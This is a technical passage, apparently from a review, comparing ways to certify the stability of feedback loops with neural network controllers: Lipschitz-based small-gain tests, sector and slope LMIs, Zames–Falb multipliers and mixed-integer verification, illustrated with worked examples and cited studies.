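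This matrix is negative definite because its quadratic form equals −(z − 0.5x)² − 0.5x². The test therefore certifies the loop that failed the direct gain test with a gain product of 2, and it proves that V at least halves at every step. Lowering λ to 0.5 gives the exact rate. V then falls to a quarter of its value or less at each step, because (0.5x − z)² + z(x − z) = 0.25x².

The neuron-level test succeeds because it uses the direction of the control input. The sector inequality forces any nonzero z to have the same sign as x, and the matrix keeps the sign of the output weight, −1. The controller can therefore only push against the state, whereas ℓ bounds only the size of the push.

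The test still rejects the diverging loop with u = +max(0, x). If z = x, the sector term is zero and V grows from Px² to 2.25Px² for any choice of P and λ.

Some loops still need shifting before they pass the sector test. One example is the earlier plant x(k+1) = 1.5 x(k) + u(k) with the controller u = max(0, −x) − 2 max(0, x). The test fails because sectors from 0 to 1 allow both neurons to output zero, in which case u(k) = 0 and the plant is unstable. But max(0, −x) = max(0, x) − x, so the same controller is −x − max(0, x). Moving −x into the plant turns the loop into the running example, which passes.

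### Why the gain test is a special case

Because the ReLU's slopes also lie between 0 and 1, the calculation for the running example works equally well with the differences δx and δz between two trajectories, and P = 1 and λ = 1 prove that all pairs converge. Wang and colleagues state the corresponding test for networks of any depth. Without disturbances or uncertainty in the plant, it requires

V(δx(k+1)) − V(δx(k)) + S < 0,

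where S is the weighted sum of slope inequalities from LipSDP, with one weight per neuron.

Any loop that passes the gain test with a bound ℓ from LipSDP also passes this full-network test. To prove it, start with the small-gain LMI,

V(δx(k+1)) − V(δx(k)) + |δx(k)|² − |δu(k)|²/ℓ² < 0,

and the LipSDP inequality divided by ℓ²,

|δu(k)|²/ℓ² − |δx(k)|² + S/ℓ² ≤ 0.

When we add them, the terms in |δx|² and |δu|² cancel, leaving

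V(δx(k+1)) − V(δx(k)) + S/ℓ² < 0.

This is the full-network inequality with the same P and with every neuron's weight divided by ℓ².

The sum might not be strictly negative if the hidden neurons change while δx and δu are both zero. Increasing ℓ slightly fixes this, because suitable weights then make the LipSDP inequality strict. The small-gain LMI is already strict, so it still holds if the increase is small enough.

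The shifted running example lets us check the result by hand. Its controller is −0.5 max(0, x) − 0.5 max(0, −x), and its plant simply delays the input by one step. Rounding ℓ up from 0.5 to 0.6, the small-gain LMI holds with P = 2 and the LipSDP inequality with weights of 0.3. The full-network test should therefore pass with P = 2 and weights of 0.3/0.36 = 0.83. If p and q are the sum and difference of the two neurons' output changes, its left side is

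−0.33p² − 0.83(q − δx)² − 1.17δx²,

which is indeed negative unless all the changes are zero.

The converse is false, since the unshifted running example passes the full-network test but fails the gain test. Wang and colleagues derive the inclusion by splitting the full inequality into a plant part and a network part. In the gain test, only |δx|² and |δu|² connect the two parts, so the test omits the product of δx and δu, which depends on the direction of the control action.

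The proof also depends on where ℓ comes from. For the network max(0, x) − max(0, −x), LipSDP gives 2, although the true constant is 1. In a loop with the plant x(k+1) = 0.6 u(k), which has gain 0.6, this network passes the gain test with ℓ = 1. It fails the full-network test because that test's inequalities allow a slope of 2, which would make the gap between trajectories grow by a factor of 1.2 per step. The gain test can therefore certify a loop that the full-network test rejects when ℓ is the exact constant, which can be found for a small ReLU network by checking every activity pattern. This can't happen when ℓ comes from the norm product, EP-LipSDP or the ECLipsE methods, because each of their bounds corresponds to a valid choice of LipSDP weights.

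### One equilibrium or all pairs

If every neuron has limits of 0 and 1, the sector test and the slope test use the same matrix. For a ReLU or tanh network, passing the sector test with these global limits therefore proves that all pairs of trajectories converge, even if the engineer only meant to study one equilibrium.

The tests differ when the sectors are narrower than the range of slopes. Between −1 and 1, tanh lies in the sector from 0.76 to 1 around zero, but its slope falls to 0.42 at the ends of the interval. A proof that relies on the lower bound of 0.76 applies only to the equilibrium.

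Narrowing a sector never makes the test harder to pass. A loop that passes the gain test with a LipSDP bound therefore also passes the test of Yin and colleagues at its equilibrium, although the sector test then proves less. In the other direction, the sector test accepts some loops that aren't incrementally stable. An example is the earlier loop x(k+1) = r(x(k)) + d(k), with

r(x) = 1.5 max(0, x − 1) − 1.5 max(0, x − 2).

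For x between −2 and 2, the second neuron outputs zero and the first neuron's output z lies between 0 and 0.5x. With d = 0, P = 1/4 and λ = 1, the left side of the sector test is

(1.5z)²/4 − x²/4 + 2z(0.5x − z) = −0.25(x − 2z)² − 0.44z².

The test passes and certifies that every trajectory starting between −2 and 2 converges to zero. But as before, when d is held at 0.75, some trajectories stay apart, including two that start inside the certified region, at 0.75 and 1.5.

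Without the disturbance, both trajectories would converge to zero and therefore to each other. The distinction matters when an outside signal, such as a steady wind or a changing command, moves the loop away from the equilibrium used in the proof.

### Choosing between the tests

The table compares the three tests. The matrix sizes are for the docking spacecraft without thruster errors or disturbances. The spacecraft has four states, and its neural controller has 514 tanh functions, including the two at the output.

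| | Gain test | Full-network slope test | Sector test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it proves | All pairs of trajectories converge | All pairs of trajectories converge | Trajectories converge to one equilibrium |
| Where it applies | Every state, if ℓ is global | Every state, if the slope limits are global | Usually an ellipsoid around the equilibrium |
| Known equilibrium | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
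| Rows in the matrix | 6 | 518 | 518 |
| Unknowns | 10 entries of P | 10 entries of P and 514 weights | 10 entries of P and 514 weights |
| After retraining | Recompute ℓ | Check the whole matrix again | Find the equilibrium and check the whole matrix again |

The gain test uses a small matrix, but ℓ must be computed separately, in a calculation that doesn't involve the plant. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the full-network test ran out of memory on a laptop with 16 gigabytes when the network reached 80 layers of 50 neurons each.

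Separating the network from the plant also makes the results easier to reuse. After retraining, the old P remains valid if the new ℓ is still below the limit. If the plant changes, for example because a robot arm picks up a load, the engineer can keep ℓ and solve only the small LMI. In the other two tests, the network's weights appear throughout the matrix. After retraining, the engineer can first try the old P and neuron weights with one eigenvalue calculation, which works if the network has changed little enough. Otherwise, the engineer has to solve the semidefinite program again.

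The sector test also requires knowing the equilibrium. In their pendulum example, Yin and colleagues kept it at the upright position by fixing the network's biases at zero during training. In a second example, their network steers a car along a lane, and every bend in the road shifts the equilibrium. They trained the network on bends with radii down to 200 metres but analysed only a straight road. An incremental test compares two trajectories on the same road, so the curvature would cancel.

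Regional versions of the slope test lie between these extremes. Hashemi and colleagues calculate the range of inputs that each neuron can receive when the network's input stays in a given region, and use the slope limits for that range. A ReLU that is always on or always off in the region then has a slope of exactly 1 or 0. The resulting inequality still compares arbitrary pairs of points in the region, so it can support an incremental proof if both trajectories stay there.

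### Multipliers that work only at an equilibrium

All of these tests treat each time step separately, and so ignore the fact that a neuron applies the same activation function at every step. Suppose φ never slopes downwards and φ(0) = 0, and let v be zero before step 0. Then the neuron's input and output satisfy

Σ z(k) (v(k) − v(k−1)) ≥ 0,

with the sum running from step 0 to any later step. To see why, let F(v) be the integral of φ from 0 to v. F is convex because φ never decreases, so z(k)(v(k) − v(k−1)) is at least F(v(k)) − F(v(k−1)). In the sum, all the F terms cancel except the last, which is nonnegative.

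O'Shea proposed constraints of this type, and Zames and Falb formalised them in 1968. These constraints, called Zames–Falb multipliers, replace a neuron's constant weight λ with one that depends on frequency, such as 1 − 0.9e^{−iω}.

Yin and colleagues used a version that links neighbouring time steps in the car example, where the network again had two layers of 32 tanh neurons. The certified ellipsoid grew to almost twice its previous volume, and the test allowed first-layer inputs up to 1.4, compared with 0.67 for sectors alone. This version needs one additional state per neuron to store information from the previous step, so for a car model with four states, the Lyapunov matrix grows from 4 rows to 68, not counting any states that describe uncertainty.

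The same constraint fails for differences between trajectories. Two short input signals to a ReLU, both zero before step 0, are enough to show this:

| k | v | v′ | v − v′ | z − z′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −3 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each signal satisfies the constraint by itself, with sums of 2 and 0, but their differences violate it, with a sum of 0 · 2 + 1 · (1 − 2) = −1. At step 0, both inputs are on the flat part of the ReLU, so the output difference is zero. At step 1, the output difference equals the input difference. The function relating the two differences therefore changes between steps, and the F terms no longer cancel. LipSDP-Network failed for the same reason, except that the function changed between neurons instead of between time steps.

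This also explains why the multipliers are valid at an equilibrium, where the second trajectory never moves and the relation between the differences is the same at every step. If the second trajectory repeats every T steps, the relation repeats too, and constraints linking steps that are T, 2T or 3T apart remain valid. *Multipliers for forced Lurye systems with slope-restricted nonlinearities* (Heath, Das and Carrasco, 2025) studies this restricted class, which Altshuller introduced. It shows that if a response with the same period as the input exists, a suitable multiplier from this class guarantees that the response is unique and attracts all others. But if the guarantee must hold for inputs of every period, these multipliers offer no advantage over the circle criterion, a classical frequency test that corresponds to a constant neuron weight.

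A loop that passes a Zames–Falb test can respond very differently to two nearly identical inputs. Heath and Carrasco (2024), in *Multiplier analysis of Lurye systems with power signals*, study a second-order plant in feedback with a saturation, a function that clips its input to between −1 and 1. At a plant gain setting of 0.6, the circle criterion proves that the incremental gain is finite. At a setting of 1, a Zames–Falb multiplier that also uses the saturation's symmetry proves that the ordinary gain is at most 31.3. They then simulate the loop's response to a step input and to the same step delayed by one sample. The two inputs differ at a single instant, but both outputs oscillate forever and never converge to each other, so the incremental gain is infinite.

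Heath and colleagues later replaced the saturation with a dead zone, which outputs zero for small inputs, and reduced the setting to 0.9. A multiplier again proves a finite gain. But when the input repeated every five steps, the simulated output did not settle into a regular cycle. Nearby trajectories separated at an average exponential rate of 0.012 per step, which indicates chaos.

Heath and colleagues leave open the possibility that such multipliers are useful in practice. They prove that a finite ordinary gain also limits the average power of the output, so weak noise added to a finite-energy input produces only a weak lasting response. The same is true around a constant input if the multiplier doesn't rely on symmetry. Heath and Carrasco add that all the examples of bad behaviour they know of have high gains. This is reassuring for a loop with a low certified gain, but it doesn't prove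 that a low gain rules out bad behaviour.

For some plants, incremental stability can be proved without multipliers. Drummond, Guiver and Turner (2025), in *A note on incremental stability of externally positive Lurie systems*, do this for linear plants in which nonnegative inputs produce nonnegative outputs, provided that the nonlinear part satisfies an incremental gain bound. Miller (2025), in *Incremental Gain Computation and Regulation of Discrete-time Positive Luré Systems*, warns that Zames–Falb multipliers can give invalid incremental certificates and instead uses linear programming to bound the incremental gains of a similar class of plants. Miller's method uses a Lipschitz bound for each input–output pair of the nonlinear part, so it too ignores the direction of the feedback. In the running example, the plant's 0.5 and the controller's 1 add up to 1.5, so the loop fails Miller's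 test.

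## Why loose Lipschitz bounds make the guarantee conservative

The gain test can reject a stable loop for two reasons. The computed bound may be higher than the network's true Lipschitz constant ℓ, or the loop may be stable because of a property of the controller that ℓ does not capture. Better algorithms for bounding ℓ reduce only the first problem, so an engineer whose loop fails the test needs to know which problem is responsible.

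### How much overestimation a loop can absorb

Let ℓ* be the reciprocal of the plant's gain, so that the test passes only if the computed bound is below ℓ*. If the true constant is ℓ and the bound overstates it by a factor κ, the loop passes exactly when

κ < ℓ*/ℓ.

In the running example after loop shifting, ℓ* = 1 and ℓ = 0.5, so the loop passes the small-gain test with any bound that overestimates ℓ by less than a factor of 2. The norm product overestimates ℓ by a factor of exactly 2, so the test fails. Before the shift, ℓ* = 0.5 and ℓ = 1, so the test fails even with the exact constant, and no estimation algorithm can help.

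An overestimate also weakens the guarantee even when the test passes, because the certified gain from disturbance to state grows with the Lipschitz bound. For the shifted loop, the exact Lipschitz constant gives the earlier gain bound of 2, the ECLipsE-Fast bound of 0.71 gives 3.4, and a bound of 0.9 would give 10.

The experiments by Wang and colleagues let us roughly separate the two losses in larger loops. The table shows certified upper bounds on the incremental gain, so lower is better. The first two loops contain networks with 20 layers of 50 neurons, and the third is the docking spacecraft.

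| Loop | Gain test with ECLipsE-SN | Gain test with EP-LipSDP | Full-network test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-state plant | 10.75 | 7.40 | 6.48 |
| Five-state plant | 11.60 | 9.82 | 7.76 |
| Docking spacecraft | 2.10 | 1.79 | 1.15 |

The first two columns come from the same test with different Lipschitz bounds, so the difference between them is estimation loss. EP-LipSDP and the full-network test rely on the same slope inequalities, so the remaining difference is mostly summary loss, though it may include some estimation loss if the solver for EP-LipSDP stopped short of the optimum. The better Lipschitz bound closes 78% of the gap between the first and last columns for the one-state plant, but only a third of it for the spacecraft.

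### Overestimates that grow with depth

Overestimates compound when a method bounds each layer separately and multiplies the results. If every layer's bound is 10% too high, the product for n layers is too high by a factor of 1.1ⁿ. A loop that can pass the stability test with an overestimate of up to a factor of 2 then passes with seven layers but fails with eight, and one that allows a factor of 20 fails at 32 layers.

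The norm product also grows with depth for the remainder −0.5|x| from the running example, even though the function stays the same. A network can compute −0.5|x| with any number of hidden layers, because taking the absolute value again doesn't change the result. Each hidden layer holds the pair max(0, h) and max(0, −h), where h is the network's input in the first hidden layer and the sum of the previous layer's pair in every later one. Each additional layer adds a weight matrix of norm 2, so the norm product is 1 for one hidden layer, 2 for two and 512 for ten, while the true Lipschitz constant remains 0.5.

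LipSDP returns 0.5 at every depth. Its bound for a whole network is never higher than the product of its bounds for successive blocks, and here the block bounds are 1 for each absolute value and 0.5 for the final scaling. Fazlyab and colleagues set out to remove this kind of estimation loss, and called the layer-by-layer product trivial.

Methods that carry information from one layer to the next don't necessarily give looser bounds as depth increases. Using ECLipsE-SN, Wang and colleagues certified gain bounds for the one-state plant of 10.75 at 20 layers, 14.74 at 100 and 10.61 at 5,000. These were different networks, so the figures don't isolate the effect of depth, but they don't grow exponentially.

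### A stable loop that LipSDP cannot certify

Some estimation loss remains even at LipSDP's optimum. LipSDP doubled the constant of max(0, x) − max(0, −x), and the same weakness can cost a stable loop its certificate. Consider the remainder

r(x) = 0.6 max(0, x) − 0.6 max(0, −x),

in a loop with a plant that only delays its input, x(k+1) = r(x(k)). The network equals 0.6x everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant is 0.6 and the state shrinks by 40% at every step.

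LipSDP returns 1.2, again because its slope inequalities let both neurons be active at once. If the input changes by Δx, they permit Δz₁ = Δx and Δz₂ = −Δx, which would change the output by 1.2Δx. Both inequalities hold with equality here, so the multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ have no effect, and no choice of them can prove a bound below 1.2. The plant has gain 1, so the product of the gains is 1.2 and the loop fails the small-gain condition.

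The full-network test fails too, because the same combination multiplies V = Pδx² by 1.44 for every choice of P and the neuron weights.

No valid test that uses only the weights and the slope limits could certify this loop. The identity function φ(v) = v also has slopes between 0 and 1, and if it replaced the ReLU in both neurons, the same weights would give x(k+1) = 1.2x(k), which diverges. Loop shifting cannot help either, because it changes neither the weights nor the slope limits. For two neurons, checking both activity patterns gives the exact Lipschitz constant, 0.6, and the loop passes the gain test with that value.

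Pairs like this are a natural way to carry a signed number through a ReLU layer, since a ReLU's output is never negative. Repeating the pair in n hidden layers leaves the function equal to 0.6x but raises LipSDP's bound to 0.6 · 2ⁿ, or about 614 for ten layers. Over a limited range, one ReLU with a bias can replace the pair and avoid the problem. The network 0.6 max(0, x + 10) − 6 equals 0.6x for x above −10, and LipSDP correctly bounds it at 0.6.

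### What the exact constant leaves out

The Lipschitz constant omits the sign of the control action, so a test that uses only this constant can be much too strict. For the running plant x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + u(k), the controller u = −c max(0, x) gives closed-loop slopes of 0.5 and 0.5 − c, so all trajectories converge to each other for every c from 0 up to 1.5. With u = +c max(0, x), they converge only for c below 0.5. Both controllers have ℓ = c, so the test must apply the stricter limit to both, which excludes two thirds of the range of c that works for the first controller.

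The Lipschitz constant also doesn't show which input affects which output. Take two copies of the running plant, with states x₁ and x₂, and let the controller be u₁ = 3 max(0, x₂) and u₂ = 0. The state x₂ halves at every step regardless of x₁, so there is no feedback through the network. The input to x₁ fades away as x₂ does, and every pair of trajectories converges. But ℓ = 3 and the plant's gain is 2, so their product is 6 and the small-gain test fails. Changing the controller to u₁ = 3 max(0, x₁) leaves both numbers the same, but now a positive x₁ is multiplied by 3.5 at every step.

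The Lipschitz constant also doesn't show where in the state space the steep parts lie. Suppose x(k+1) = f(x(k)), where f is odd. For x ≥ 0, f(x) equals 0.5x up to x = 10, rises with slope 3 from 5 to 8 between x = 10 and x = 11, and stays at 8 from there on. After one step, every state is between −8 and 8, where the slope is 0.5, so all trajectories converge to each other. The loop still fails the gain test because the Lipschitz constant of f is ℓ = 3.

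As in the earlier loop with a steep middle section, a constant disturbance can keep trajectories apart. With a constant disturbance of 4, a trajectory that starts at 8 stays at 8 and one that starts at 12 stays at 12. The rejection therefore withholds a valid certificate only if the engineer can rule out disturbances of that size.

### The converse of the small-gain theorem

The limit ℓ* cannot be raised for all controllers at once. Khong and van der Schaft (2017) prove this in *The converse of the passivity and small-gain theorems for input-output maps* for continuous-time plants that are linear and time-invariant, and for some time-varying ones. If one finite bound on the loop's gain holds for every controller of gain at most ℓ, including nonlinear controllers, then the plant's gain must be below 1/ℓ.

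Their proof turns the assumption into a statement about two quadratic inequalities. Whenever the signals in the loop satisfy the controller's gain limit, they must also be small relative to the external inputs. For a time-invariant linear plant G, the S-procedure lossless theorem of Megretski and Treil says that one such inequality can imply the other only if some multiplier μ ≥ 0 combines them into a single inequality that holds for all signals compatible with the plant. With the external inputs set to zero, the combined inequality becomes

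‖v‖² + ‖Gv‖² + μ(ℓ²‖Gv‖² − ‖v‖²) ≤ 0

for every plant input v. The first two terms are positive unless v is zero, so the bracket must be negative. That means ‖Gv‖ < ‖v‖/ℓ, which is the small-gain condition.

Control theorists had long known this result for linear systems, and it depends on the assumptions about the plant. Cyrus (2021), in *Generalized Necessary and Sufficient Robust Boundedness Results for Feedback Systems*, explains why proofs of necessity typically need linearity and time-invariance when proofs of sufficiency don't. This kind of exactness isn't unique to the small-gain theorem. *Unified Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Robust Stability of Interconnected Sector-Bounded Systems* (2018) covers the small-gain, passivity and circle theorems with one result. Each test can be exact for its own class of controllers and still be very conservative for a particular controller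 in that class.

In robust control, engineers want a condition that is exact for the whole class, because the class represents a part of the system that nobody knows in detail. A trained network's weights, however, are known, and the network may be nothing like the controller that destabilizes the loop.

The destabilising controller need not even be something a network can compute. Consider the plant

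x₁(k+1) = −0.5 x₂(k) + u(k), x₂(k+1) = x₁(k),

with a controller that measures only x₁. The gain from u to x₁ is 2, so ℓ* = 0.5. The controller u(k) = −0.5 x₁(k−1) reaches this limit and produces x₁(k+1) = −x₁(k−1), an oscillation that never dies out. But this controller has to remember the previous measurement, which a feedforward network cannot do. A network that computes u = c x₁ keeps the loop stable for every c between −1.5 and 1.5, three times the range that the gain test accepts.

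At the small-gain limit, a controller without memory can also keep this loop from converging if its gain changes over time. For example, if u = c x₁ and c alternates between −0.5 and 0.5, the state can follow the sequence 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1 and so on forever. A controller's gain can change while it is still learning, so the small-gain limit is less conservative for it than for a controller whose training is finished.

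### Networks that imitate a predictive controller

Model predictive control (MPC) solves an optimisation problem at every step to plan several steps ahead, then applies only the first input. It can be too slow for fast systems, so engineers train networks to imitate it. The imitation error e(x) is the network's output minus the MPC controller's output. In *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, Fabiani and Goulart (2021) treat this error as a disturbance on the already stable MPC loop. In effect, this is a loop shift that moves the whole MPC controller into the plant.

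If the largest error anywhere in the permitted region is below a limit ζ, the state is guaranteed to reach a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium. The state then converges exponentially to the equilibrium if this neighbourhood lies inside the surrounding region where the MPC controller is linear, and the Lipschitz constant of the error in that linear region is below a second limit, ϑ.

The limit ϑ comes from an argument much like the small-gain theorem. Suppose that without the error the state shrinks at least as fast as ςλᵏ, where ς is a constant and λ < 1. Then

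ϑ = −λ ln λ / (sς),

where s accounts for the size of B and the choice of norm. For the plant x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + e(k), we have λ = 0.5 and ς = s = 1, so ϑ is about 0.35. The small-gain limit for this plant is 0.5. The difference arises because the proof replaces a growth factor 1 + a with the larger e^a. Fabiani and Goulart suggest that an adversarially chosen error just above their limits could conceivably prevent convergence, but in this example no error with a Lipschitz constant between 0.35 and 0.5 can do so.

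The conditions were tested on six mass-spring-damper systems with four to eight states and networks of 41 to 73 neurons. A mixed-integer program, which uses a binary variable to represent whether each ReLU is on or off, computed the exact Lipschitz constant of the error. All six networks met the limit on the size of the error. Four also met the Lipschitz limit, one of them narrowly, with a constant of 0.17 against a limit of 0.19. The other two exceeded their Lipschitz limits by a wide margin, with constants of 1.49 against 0.14 and 0.8 against 0.1.

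The two networks that failed still controlled their systems almost exactly as MPC did. Over 1,000 starting states, the average relative difference in control cost was around 10⁻⁵. But the simulations stopped once the state was within 0.001 of the equilibrium, so they don't show that it would have converged to the equilibrium. The Lipschitz constants were exact, so estimation error can't explain the failures.

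An error can be tiny and still have a steep slope. Take x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + e(x(k)) with e(x) = 0.001 sin(1000x). The error never exceeds 0.001, but its Lipschitz constant is 1. The state always ends up within 0.002 of zero but generally doesn't reach it. From a small positive starting value, it settles near 0.0019. The test therefore correctly fails to prove convergence to zero, although few engineers would care about such a small offset. Ordinary training on samples of the MPC controller's output reduces the size of the error but does little to control its slope.

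Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, compared these conditions with a more direct test on a double integrator. They trained ReLU networks of various depths and widths on 1,000 samples of an MPC controller. The largest permitted Lipschitz constant of the error was 0.0436, but the actual constants were generally orders of magnitude larger. The larger networks met the 0.1673 limit on the size of the error, which guarantees convergence to some neighbourhood of the equilibrium, but none met the limit of 0.0010 needed to bring the state into the region where the Lipschitz condition applies.

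The direct test uses the MPC controller's optimal cost as a Lyapunov function. A mixed-integer quadratic program searches for the state at which the network reduces this cost the least. If the cost still falls there by a required margin, it falls everywhere in the region searched. The program represents every ReLU exactly and evaluates the control input the network produces at each state, so it needs no slope bound or gain. The test certified asymptotic stability for most of the networks, including very small ones that had failed even the looser limit on the size of the error. The exceptions had one hidden layer of 8 to 12 neurons, and Schwan and colleagues attribute those failures to chance in training.

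The main case study was a DC-DC power converter, a circuit that changes one voltage to another. The plant has two states, current and voltage, and one input, the fraction of each cycle that the switch is on. The controller ran 10,000 times a second on an inexpensive microcontroller. Unusually, one layer of its network solved a small optimisation problem with three variables. After training on 5,000 samples, the network's largest deviation from the MPC controller was 0.24, on an input that ranges from 0 to 1. The mixed-integer quadratic test nevertheless certified the loop as stable.

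A second converter controller used a conventional network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons to imitate a version of MPC designed to withstand input disturbances of up to 0.1. A mixed-integer linear program found that the network's largest error was 0.073. Because this is below 0.1, the state is proven to reach a small region around the target, where a linear controller can take over and complete the convergence. The proof depends only on the size of the error, not on its slope.

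These certificates guarantee convergence to one equilibrium for a bounded set of states, not convergence between all pairs of trajectories. They are also slow to compute because each neuron adds a binary variable, and in the experiments the solving time grew exponentially with the network's width and depth. For the first converter controller, Schwan and colleagues still used a Lipschitz bound for one step, to calculate a set of starting states from which stability is guaranteed, and they describe this set as very conservative.

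## Describing the controller by more than one number

Several methods use some of the information that ℓ leaves out and still keep the stability calculation small. They fall between the mixed-integer test, which models every neuron but soon becomes too slow, and the gain test, which reduces the network to the single number ℓ.

### Separate slope limits for each input and output

Jin and Lavaei give every input–output pair its own limits. When only input j of the controller changes, output i must change with a slope between αᵢⱼ and βᵢⱼ. To compare two arbitrary inputs, they turn one into the other by changing one entry at a time. Let qᵢⱼ be the change in output i when entry j changes. The pieces add up to the total change, δuᵢ = qᵢ₁ + qᵢ₂ + …, and each piece satisfies

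(qᵢⱼ − αᵢⱼ δxⱼ)(βᵢⱼ δxⱼ − qᵢⱼ) ≥ 0.

This has the same form as a neuron's slope inequality, but there is now one inequality per input–output pair instead of one per neuron. The stability test gives each inequality a weight λᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and requires

V(δx(k+1)) − V(δx(k)) + Σ λᵢⱼ (qᵢⱼ − αᵢⱼ δxⱼ)(βᵢⱼ δxⱼ − qᵢⱼ) < 0

for all δx and q that are not all zero. Jin and Lavaei write the condition in continuous time, measure the state from the equilibrium, and add terms that bound the gain from the exploration signal to the state. In either form it is an LMI in P and the weights. With n states and m control inputs, the matrix above has n + nm rows, so a network of any size that reads four states and produces two forces needs only 12.

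For a plant with one state and one input, the new inequality has the same effect as loop shifting. It requires δu to differ from the midpoint of the slope interval times δx by at most half the interval's width times |δx|. With slope limits of −1 and 0, the controller −max(0, x) in the running example therefore passes directly, without anyone choosing a shift.

With several inputs, the limits also describe which measurement affects which output. In the earlier example with two copies of the running plant, the controller u₁ = 3 max(0, x₂), u₂ = 0 failed the gain test because the product of the gains was 6. The test that uses the limits passes with V = δx₁² + 25 δx₂² when they are set to −3 and 3 for the effect of x₂ on u₁, and to zero for every other pair. These limits don't specify the sign of the slope, but they do rule out any signal returning from x₁ to x₂, which is enough for the test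 to pass.

LipSDP can supply limits on the slope of each output with respect to each input. Keeping one column of the first weight matrix and one row of the last leaves a network with a single input and a single output, and a Lipschitz bound for that network limits the slope from above and below. Fixing the other inputs only changes the first-layer biases, which LipSDP doesn't use, so the bound holds whatever those inputs are. Bounding fᵢ(x) − c xⱼ instead gives an interval centred on c, which can prove that a slope is always positive or always negative. This takes at least one LipSDP calculation for every input-output pair.

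Separate slope limits for each input can also be looser than the single bound ℓ. Wherever it is differentiable, the function max(x₁, x₂) has slope 1 in one input and 0 in the other, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Limits of 0 and 1 on each slope also allow both to be 1 at once, which would make the constant √2. An engineer can avoid this looseness by including the plain Lipschitz inequality in the same LMI with its own weight.

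Jin and Lavaei studied how conservative their test is. They replaced the controller with a larger class in which a separate block produces each qᵢⱼ. Each block must stay within its own limits but is otherwise arbitrary, and its output may depend on past inputs. If the loop is stable for every such combination of blocks, their semidefinite program has a solution. The test is therefore exact for the larger class, and it is conservative only because a real network can't vary its slopes so freely. The small-gain theorem has a similar converse for a still larger class.

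### Flight formation and power-grid control

Jin and Lavaei tried the method on two problems in which several policies learn at once. In the first, four aircraft must settle into a formation, and each policy receives only the distances to neighbouring aircraft. In the second, the generators in a standard model of the New England power grid adjust their mechanical power to restore the grid's frequency after a disturbance. Each generator exchanges measurements with only some of the others. In both cases, a simpler linear controller already stabilises the plant.

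The table shows the largest Lipschitz constant that the test could certify for the policies.

| Information about the policies | Flight formation | Power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant only | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Also which measurements each policy reads | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Also the sign of each slope, as observed in training | 2.5 | 1.1 |

The second row takes no extra work to obtain, because the designer decides which measurements a policy reads. It was also enough for the flight problem, where the policies stayed below 1.2 throughout training. In the runs that Jin and Lavaei show, the trained policies had a lower control cost than the linear controllers, at 41.0 versus 58.3 for the aircraft and 23.9 versus 50.8 for the grid.

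The third row is weaker evidence. During training, Jin and Lavaei monitored the slope for each pair, and if it was consistently positive, they set its lower limit to −0.1 times the upper one. They treated negative slopes in the same way. But the theorem requires the limits to hold at every state in the region considered, and slopes observed during training don't establish that. The figures of 2.5 and 1.1 therefore depend on an unproved assumption. LipSDP bounds on fᵢ(x) − c xⱼ could in principle prove it.

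The certificates also depend on the plants' own nonlinearities. Both sets of equations contain sines, and Jin and Lavaei describe their deviation from a straight line using slope limits and Zames–Falb multipliers. These multipliers are valid relative to an equilibrium, so the result doesn't cover all pairs of trajectories. The slope limits hold for roll angles up to 90 degrees and for differences of up to 60 degrees between the generators' voltage angles, but the semidefinite program doesn't prove that the angles stay within those ranges.

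### Lipschitz constants that hold only in a region

Any certificate that uses regional limits needs such a proof, and regional limits can be much tighter than global ones. In the earlier loop x(k+1) = f(x(k)) + d(k), the function f has slope 0.5 up to |x| = 10, slope 3 between 10 and 11, and slope 0 beyond that. The plant is a one-step delay with gain 1, so the product of the gains equals the Lipschitz constant of f. That constant is 3 globally, so the loop fails the gain test, but it is only 0.5 for |x| ≤ 10.

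Using the smaller constant appears circular, because the constant is valid only if the state stays in the region, and the argument that the state stays there relies on the constant. *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (Wang, Weng and Daniel, 2019) resolves this by limiting the size of the disturbance and then arguing one step at a time.

Measuring a signal by its peak, the largest magnitude it ever reaches, makes it possible to cover disturbances that never die out and so have infinite energy. A linear plant with one input and one output has a peak gain equal to the sum of the absolute values of its response to a single unit pulse. For the plant in the running example, this is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, which happens to equal its ordinary gain.

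Suppose the plant starts from rest, the controller outputs zero for a zero measurement, and ℓ is its Lipschitz constant for measurements of size at most R. Let g be the plant's peak gain from control input to measurement, let h be its peak gain from disturbance to measurement, and let W be the largest disturbance. If the plant model is exact, their condition amounts to gℓ < 1 and

gℓR + hW ≤ R.

At step 0 the controller has not yet acted, so the measurement is at most hW and therefore at most R. Now suppose every measurement before step T was at most R. The regional constant was valid at all those steps, so every control input so far was at most ℓR. The plant takes at least one step to respond, so the measurement at step T depends only on those earlier inputs and the disturbance. It is at most gℓR + hW, which the condition keeps at or below R. By induction, the measurement is at most R at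 every step. The proof uses the regional constant only at steps where it has already been shown to be valid.

In the example, g = h = 1, ℓ = 0.5 and R = 10, so the condition allows disturbances up to 5. The argument also works for any starting state between −10 and 10. Two trajectories that start in this range stay in it, and the gap between them halves at every step. The earlier trajectories that stayed at 8 and 12 under a constant disturbance of 4 don't contradict this, because 12 is outside the region. If we enlarge the region to include 12, the Lipschitz constant over it becomes 3 and the test correctly fails.

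### Boxes instead of Lipschitz constants

Wang, Weng and Daniel then drop the Lipschitz constant. They choose a box of measurements, with a separate limit for each entry, and use a neural network verifier to bound every control input the network can produce from that box. If those inputs and the disturbance can't push the measurements out of the box, the same step-by-step argument shows that the loop never leaves it. They prove that this test succeeds whenever the Lipschitz version does.

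The output of the function f above never exceeds 8 in size, so the box |x| ≤ 8 + W works for a disturbance of any size W. The Lipschitz bound of 3 would allow outputs as large as 3(8 + W), which is too large to show that the state stays in the box. The box test proves only boundedness. For example, with a constant disturbance of 4, the trajectories at 8 and 12 both stay in their box but never approach each other. The test needs only the range of the network's outputs, so it also works for controllers that jump between discrete output levels and have no Lipschitz constant.

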